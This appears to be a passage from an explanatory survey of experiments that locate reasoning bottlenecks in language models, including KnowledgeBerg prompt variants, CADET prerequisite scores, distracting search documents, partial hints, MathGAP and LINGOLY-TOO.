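The part with the lowest score isn't necessarily the bottleneck either, and in CADET, a study that the next section describes, it rarely was. A model may also answer without using the part being tested. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate answers in the internal activity of a small Llama 3 model. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite usually showed up first. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director's name. Their method can miss information stored in another form, but the model may have gone straight from the film to the year. If so, asking it to name the director tests a step that it doesn't use.

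A model's written reasoning does not reliably show the steps it took. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini answered 49.8% of the Wikipedia questions correctly from memory, but it gave both a correct answer and reasoning that supported every required fact for only 22.9%. Some of the other correct answers were probably luck. For example, a model might name a former president instead of the current one and still give the right birthplace for the president's spouse, because both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. In other cases, the model may have used a fact without writing it down. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) likewise found that models could answer two-hop questions correctly without answering the sub-questions correctly. In up to 18% of cases, they answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong.

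KnowledgeBerg's labels depend on written reasoning of this kind. If a model lists 60 of the 88 constellations and then picks the wrong group, a labeller will probably mark the error as one of completeness. But the model may have stored the other 28 and failed to identify them as necessary, or it may have chosen an answer from memory before writing the list.

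## Experiments that supply a missing part or change one factor

An intervention is a deliberate change to the prompt or the item to see what happens to accuracy. Researchers can use one to test for a bottleneck that accuracy curves and error labels can only suggest. For example, suppose a model picks the wrong group of constellations, and a researcher asks again with all 88 constellations in the prompt. If the model now answers correctly, missing facts probably contributed to the failure. If it still answers wrongly, something else is going wrong too.

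### KnowledgeBerg's prompt variants

Zhang and colleagues tried five variants of their default prompt on the 11 open models. In the first, they supplied the full set. In the second, they asked the model to reason step by step, and in the third, they asked it to list the members it considered relevant before choosing an option. In the last two, they added step-by-step reasoning to the first and third variants.

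| Prompt | Average accuracy | Gain over default |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 31.9% | |
| List candidates first | 33.3% | 1.4 points |
| Full set supplied | 33.9% | 2.0 |
| Chain of thought | 34.1% | 2.2 |
| List candidates first, then chain of thought | 34.4% | 2.5 |
| Full set supplied and chain of thought | 46.8% | 14.9 |

Supplying the set and asking for step-by-step reasoning each add about 2 points, but together they add 14.9. Most of the joint gain is therefore an interaction:

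14.9 − 2.0 − 2.2 = 10.7 points

The average over all 17 languages is similar. Chain of thought adds 3.1 points without the full set and 13.6 points with it, so the interaction is 10.5 points. This shows that the result doesn't depend on English, but it isn't an independent replication because the questions and models are the same in every language.

#### Why the facts have no fixed share of the failure

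Because of the interaction, the gain from supplying the facts depends on whether they are added before or after chain of thought. Supplying them first raises accuracy from 31.9% to 33.9%, a gain of 2.0 points. Supplying them after chain of thought raises accuracy from 34.1% to 46.8%, a gain of 12.7 points. The facts therefore account for 13% of the joint gain when added first and 85% when added second. Chain of thought likewise adds 2.2 points when it comes first and 12.9 when it comes second.

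A researcher could average the gains from adding the facts and chain of thought in either order, which credits 7.35 points to the facts and 7.55 to chain of thought. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff fairly. But it is a convention for sharing credit, and no single change to the prompt produces a gain of 7.35 points.

The interaction is also larger than it would be if recall and reasoning failed independently. Under independence, supplying the set would multiply accuracy by the same factor with or without chain of thought, so accuracy with both would be 34.1 × 33.9 / 31.9, or 36.2%. Correcting for guessing hardly changes this prediction. The actual accuracy is more than 10 points higher.

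A likely explanation is that each change makes the other useful. A model that answers at once has little chance to filter and count a long list, even if it is given the list, while a model that counts carefully will often reach the wrong total if its list is incomplete. Neither stage is the single bottleneck, because most of the available improvement requires both changes.

#### What the two changes repair

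Adding a list to the prompt and using chain of thought can each repair more than one of KnowledgeBerg's three stages. The list supplies facts, but it also indicates which set matters, so it may repair awareness as well as completeness. Chain of thought can reduce counting errors, but it can also help the model recall more facts, as Calderon and colleagues found, and identify what the question requires.

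The supplied list may still leave out facts the model needs. For instance, it names the constellations but not what each one depicts. Missing knowledge may therefore explain some of the 53% of answers that were still wrong with both changes.

#### Why the listing prompt is a weak test of awareness

Zhang and colleagues included the listing prompt partly to see whether models would identify a question's requirements better if they wrote down the relevant facts first. It raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, or 0.3 points when the model was already using chain of thought. This could mean that failure to identify the requirements is rarely the problem, or that the prompt doesn't correct it.

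A model may identify the set it needs and still list its members badly. Most of these models listed the sets poorly even when asked for them directly, so many of their candidate lists were probably incomplete or wrong, and a wrong list can cause errors in the reasoning that follows. A model that hasn't identified the requirement may list only a few members, because the prompt lets the model decide what is relevant and doesn't say that the list must be complete. The published example questions also name the set they depend on, which leaves little for a model to discover.

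### Voting, checking and retrieval

Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that use more computation for each question. In self-consistency, a model answers several times with some randomness, and the most common answer is used. In self-verification, the model chooses the best of its own answers. In self-refinement, it criticises and revises an answer. With retrieval, a search program gives the model passages from a small collection the researchers assembled while building the benchmark.

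| Method | Average accuracy of the 11 models |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 31.9% |
| One answer with chain of thought | 34.1% |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 35.2% |
| Model selects the best of 16 answers | 34.9% |
| Retrieved passages, best search method | 34.7% |
| One round of self-refinement | 32.0% |
| Three rounds of self-refinement | 28.1% |

Voting was the best of these methods for every model. Zhang and colleagues infer that a substantial portion of the errors comes from unstable execution of the reasoning. But they compare voting with the default prompt, and their voting prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Compared with a single chain-of-thought answer, 16 votes added only 1.1 points, though this comparison isn't exact because the votes used random sampling and the single answer didn't.

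The inference would be doubtful even if the gain were larger, because voting also averages out recall errors. Suppose a model reasons perfectly but sometimes omits a member of the set, and not always the same one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over seven options. A vote over 16 answers would almost always be correct. If the model omitted the same member every time, voting wouldn't help. Voting can therefore distinguish errors that vary between answers from errors that repeat, but not recall errors from reasoning errors. A better test would repeat the vote with the full set in the prompt, so that recall of the members can't vary.

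Retrieval helped surprisingly little, given that the collection came from the benchmark's own source material. Retrieved passages raised accuracy by only 0.6 points over chain of thought alone, while the full set raised it by 12.7. The passages may not have contained the whole list, or the models may have failed to find it in up to 12,000 characters of text.

The result also suggests that the 512-token limit doesn't explain the interaction, because the retrieval runs allowed 4,096 tokens and still averaged only 34.7%.

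### CADET: supplying the answers to sub-questions

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to many tasks at once in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*. Google DeepMind researchers and academic colleagues released the paper's benchmark, CADET, in September 2026. It has 10 tasks that involve images or videos, divided into 46 sub-tasks with more than 33,000 questions. The researchers mapped each sub-task's prerequisites, which are the earlier sub-tasks whose answers it needs. The simplest maps, such as the one for adding up dice, have few layers, while the one for the causes of traffic events has several long chains.

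Hu and colleagues tested 12 models from six families, with thinking set to high where they could adjust it. For each prerequisite, they gave the model the correct answer, an incorrect answer or nothing. People wrote and checked the questions and correct answers, and the incorrect answers were picked at random from the possible answers. The table gives average accuracy on the sub-tasks that have prerequisites.

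| Kind of sub-task | No help | Correct prerequisites | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

Models did worst on cognitive tasks without help, but these tasks rose to second place when the models were given correct prerequisites. Hu and colleagues therefore attribute 54% of the errors on cognitive tasks to failures on prerequisites, so the low scores without help may not mean that reasoning was the models' main weakness. Spatial and temporal tasks improved much less, so the remaining weakness there probably lies in the tasks themselves or in prerequisites that the map leaves out.

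The experiment also revealed differences between models that looked similar. Once they had the prerequisites, the four strongest models reached nearly the same accuracy, 88% to 91% on perception and 80% to 83% on cognition. But GPT-5.4 lost more to upstream errors in perception than the Gemini models, while the Gemini models lost more in cognition, so a developer would need to improve different prerequisites in GPT-5.4 than in the Gemini models.

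#### Necessity and sufficiency

Hu and colleagues measured the importance of each prerequisite in two ways. The sufficiency score (S-score) is the share of failures that disappears when the model receives only that prerequisite:

S = (accuracy with it alone − accuracy with none) / (1 − accuracy with none)

The necessity score (N-score) is the share of successes that disappears when the model receives all the prerequisites except that one:

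N = (accuracy with all − accuracy with all but this one) / accuracy with all

In one task about the order of events seen from several viewpoints, supplying the answer to a single sub-task raised final accuracy from 27% to 65%. Dividing this gain of 0.38 by the largest possible gain, 0.73, gives an S-score of 0.52. Negative scores count as zero. Hu and colleagues also calculated versions of both scores that compare other combinations of correct, incorrect and missing answers.

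The scores are lower bounds because accuracy measures only the net change. If the supplied answer corrected some responses but made others wrong, it must have corrected more than 52% of the failures to produce the same net gain. The true share in this example could be anywhere from 52% to 89%. The method's most debatable assumption is that giving a model an answer is equivalent to the model having worked it out.

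The S-score resembles the effect of making a repair first, and the N-score resembles the effect of making it last, so comparing them shows how much the order matters. For KnowledgeBerg's full set, S is 2.0 / 68.1, or 3%, while N is 12.7 / 46.8, or 27%. Hu and colleagues found almost no prerequisites with this combination of low sufficiency and high necessity. One reason for the difference may be that most of CADET's models already reasoned at length before receiving any help, whereas KnowledgeBerg's models needed a separate instruction to do so.

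CADET often showed the opposite pattern, especially in the strongest models. Supplying any one of several prerequisites could fix many failures, but leaving one out did little harm when the model had the rest. In an invented example, supplying either of two answers raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, and supplying both raises it to 62%. Each answer adds 20 points if supplied first but only 2 if supplied second. The interaction is negative because the two answers largely provide the same help.

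#### The best prerequisite to repair

Supplying only the most helpful prerequisite achieved an average of 84% of the gain from supplying all of them, across the eight tasks that don't consist mainly of one repeated step. The most helpful prerequisite was rarely the one that models answered least accurately. In tasks with many connected prerequisites (5.25 on average), supplying the least accurate one achieved 36% of the full gain, compared with 76% for the most helpful one. In tasks with about three prerequisites, the difference between the two was only about 8 percentage points.

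By definition, the best choice can't score lower than any other, so only the size of the gap is informative. That size may be somewhat exaggerated, because CADET has about 110 instances per task and estimates for individual prerequisites are therefore noisy. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Even so, the gap between 36% and 76% is a strong reason not to repair whichever part has the lowest score.

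#### Why incorrect answers sometimes helped

Incorrect prerequisite answers lowered the accuracy of all 12 models on perception and spatial tasks but raised the accuracy of 10 of the 12 on cognitive tasks. A false answer doesn't supply the missing fact, so something else in the prompt must have helped those 10 models.

The added text may have shown the models which sub-questions mattered. They may also have recognised an answer as wrong and worked out the right one. Part of the gain from correct prerequisites may come from the same effects, so the 54% figure doesn't show that upstream errors alone caused that share of the failures.

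This effect was strongest in tasks that repeat a step many times, such as choosing successive actions. An incorrect answer to the previous step raised accuracy on the next action by 12 points at the first step and by 30 points from the 14th step on, where it helped about as much as a correct answer. Perhaps the model doesn't have to trace the whole path when it is given any position, and the correct action is often the same for a wrong position as for the right one. Incorrect answers barely helped when the model had to state its position.

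When a correct answer described a place in the image, the researchers drew it there as a box or path, but they gave incorrect answers only as text. The difference between the two conditions therefore includes the effect of the drawing. A fourth condition, with the sub-question but no answer, would help separate the effect of the answer from the effect of knowing what to ask.

### Correct sources and distracting ones

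Experiments that supply facts usually leave out the extraneous material that surrounds those facts in practice. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this material matters for models that search the web. On 144 questions about facts that change, such as records and recent results, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6%.

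For each failure, the researchers first checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They then reran the model with only the correct sources. If it still failed, they classified the failure as one of interpretation. If it succeeded, they put the other documents back and ran it again, and counted a new failure as distraction. When the original search had missed evidence, they added the missing sources and ran the same tests, so one wrong answer could count as both a search failure and a failure to use the evidence.

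| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to use the evidence correctly | 88.9% | 100% |
| Failure to search for or find the evidence | 27.8% | 23.1% |

Hu, Singh and colleagues conclude that using the evidence is the main bottleneck. The samples are small, as the percentages and reported significance levels are consistent with 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 answered 43 questions wrongly and Gemini 51, so the researchers presumably excluded many cases, for instance because the official answer had become outdated.

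A second experiment gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. The sets always included the correct sources, and only the other documents changed.

| Other documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated | 64.6% |
| Outdated, or about a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus false or falsely redated ones | 43.1% |
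| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The prompt always contained the necessary facts, but accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 34.0%, so a model's performance can depend on what accompanies those facts. KnowledgeBerg's supplied lists are like the first row, so a model that had to find the list among other documents would probably score below 46.8%.

Prompt length can't explain the differences in accuracy between the four conditions with distracting documents, because the number and length of those documents were similar in all four. On a subset of 64 questions, accuracy was 62.5% with five outdated documents and 57.8% with 20, and the position of the correct source made little difference. Sixty-four questions are too few to rule out a modest effect of length, but any such effect is likely to be much smaller than the 31-point drop from outdated documents to the hardest condition.

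Models could often recognise bad documents when asked. With web addresses visible, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 57.6% when it was made to judge and filter the documents before answering. This resembles a failure of awareness, since the model could judge the evidence but didn't do so adequately when asked only for an answer.

#### Partial hints

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, April 2026) reported that giving a model one correct intermediate fact can make it more confident in wrong answers. The test used 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue and added zero to three correct facts to Claude Sonnet's prompt, which also contained retrieved documents.

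| Correct facts added | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

Lathkar separated the questions on which a more elaborate retrieval system had originally done better than the simple one from the rest, then measured how confidently the model worded its answers. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen question from the first group has a more confidently worded answer than a randomly chosen one from the second. A score of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't distinguish the groups. Since the groups stayed the same when the hints changed, a higher score doesn't directly show that more answers were confident and wrong.

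The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is also uncertain. The reported significance tests compare each score with 0.5, not with the previous score, and the standard error of a score from 160 questions is at least about 0.04. The confidence measure partly counts names in the answer, so a hint that contains a name could raise measured confidence without changing the model's certainty. The pattern also varied between models. Claude Haiku's score peaked with two facts, and Llama 3.1 8B's showed no peak after one fact.

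A model given 60 of the 88 constellations may treat the list as complete and count it confidently. So if a researcher supplies only part of a set and accuracy doesn't improve, that doesn't show that missing facts are unimportant.

### Changing the item

Researchers can also give the model no help and change only one property of the question, so that the questions they compare don't also differ in topic or wording.

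#### Longer chains or more premises

*MathGAP* (2024) introduced a way to do this for arithmetic word problems. A program builds a proof tree, a diagram of how the facts in a problem lead to its answer, and then turns the tree into text. The researcher can set the tree's depth, its width (the number of starting facts, or premises) and the order of its facts. The problem states all the premises, so the model doesn't need to recall any of them.

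*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of MathGAP problem. In a chain problem, each step combines the previous result with one new fact. For example, Ann has three apples, Ben has two more than Ann, and Cara has four more than Ben. In a single-step problem, all the facts feed into one inference, such as adding up what Ann, Ben and Cara have. Chain and single-step problems with the same number of facts require the same number of arithmetic operations, so comparing them changes the depth of the reasoning but not the number of facts or operations. The table gives accuracy before any special training.

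| Model | 7 facts, chain | 7 facts, single step | 11 facts, chain | 11 facts, single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | 74% | 62% | 15% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59% | 93% | 33% | 70% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 94% | 100% | 83% | 88% |

The two Qwen models did worse on chains, as one would expect if depth made problems harder. With seven facts, Llama 3.2 3B did about equally well on both kinds of problem, but with 11 it did much worse on the single-step ones. These are small models, and chance may shift individual figures by several points. Still, the large differences suggest that depth and the number of facts affect models differently, so a single ranking of difficulty factors won't hold for all of them.

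Reinforcement learning also removed the weakness in Llama 3.2 3B. After Mordig and colleagues trained the model on problems with fewer than 11 facts, it scored 94% on both kinds of problem with 11 facts. Its original score of 15% therefore didn't reflect a fixed limit on how many facts it could combine.

The problems don't fully separate depth from the number of facts. Mordig and colleagues point out that a solver can replace the single step with a series of two-number steps. For example, adding 11 numbers one at a time takes a chain of 10 additions, although the shortest proof has only one step. The two kinds of problem also use different rules of inference, so differences in accuracy may partly reflect how well a model applies each rule.

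#### Disguising a problem to block prior knowledge

An experiment can also make a model's existing knowledge useless instead of supplying facts. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new phrases. A model that already knows the language can skip that reasoning.

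Khouja and colleagues replaced the letters of each language consistently, so that the words became unrecognisable but the grammar still worked. Each problem needed its own replacement rules. For example, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u. The rules could swap the pair e and i with the pair o and u, but splitting either pair would have hidden the pattern that the solver needed to find. With up to six disguised versions of each problem, the benchmark has 6,995 sub-questions.

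The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and at most 0.48 on the disguised ones. Several checks suggest that prior knowledge explains part of the drop. Without the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o answered 8% of the original sub-questions correctly and 2% of the disguised ones. On the harder problems, the drop was larger for languages with more speakers, which models have probably seen more often. A similar drop appeared on five problems that weren't yet online, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.

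But the disguise also makes problems harder for other reasons. In a randomised trial with 172 people on six fairly easy problems, scores were 5.7 points lower for the disguised versions. On the same problems, models that reason before answering scored 5.8 points lower. People who don't know a language have no prior knowledge of it for the disguise to remove, so unfamiliar letter sequences probably make problems harder in themselves. The drop of about 11 points on the full benchmark may therefore overstate how much the models had relied on prior knowledge.

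Text with unusual letter sequences could also be harder for a model to process because it breaks into less useful tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this by splitting the text into single letters for a multilingual model. That didn't improve its scores on the disguised problems, but the model scored below 10% throughout, so the test couldn't have shown much.

In a small follow-up, the researchers wrote guidance on the reasoning steps for two disguised problems and gave it to four models, whose average score rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Since the disguise made it hard to use knowledge of the language, most of this gain probably came from help with the reasoning.
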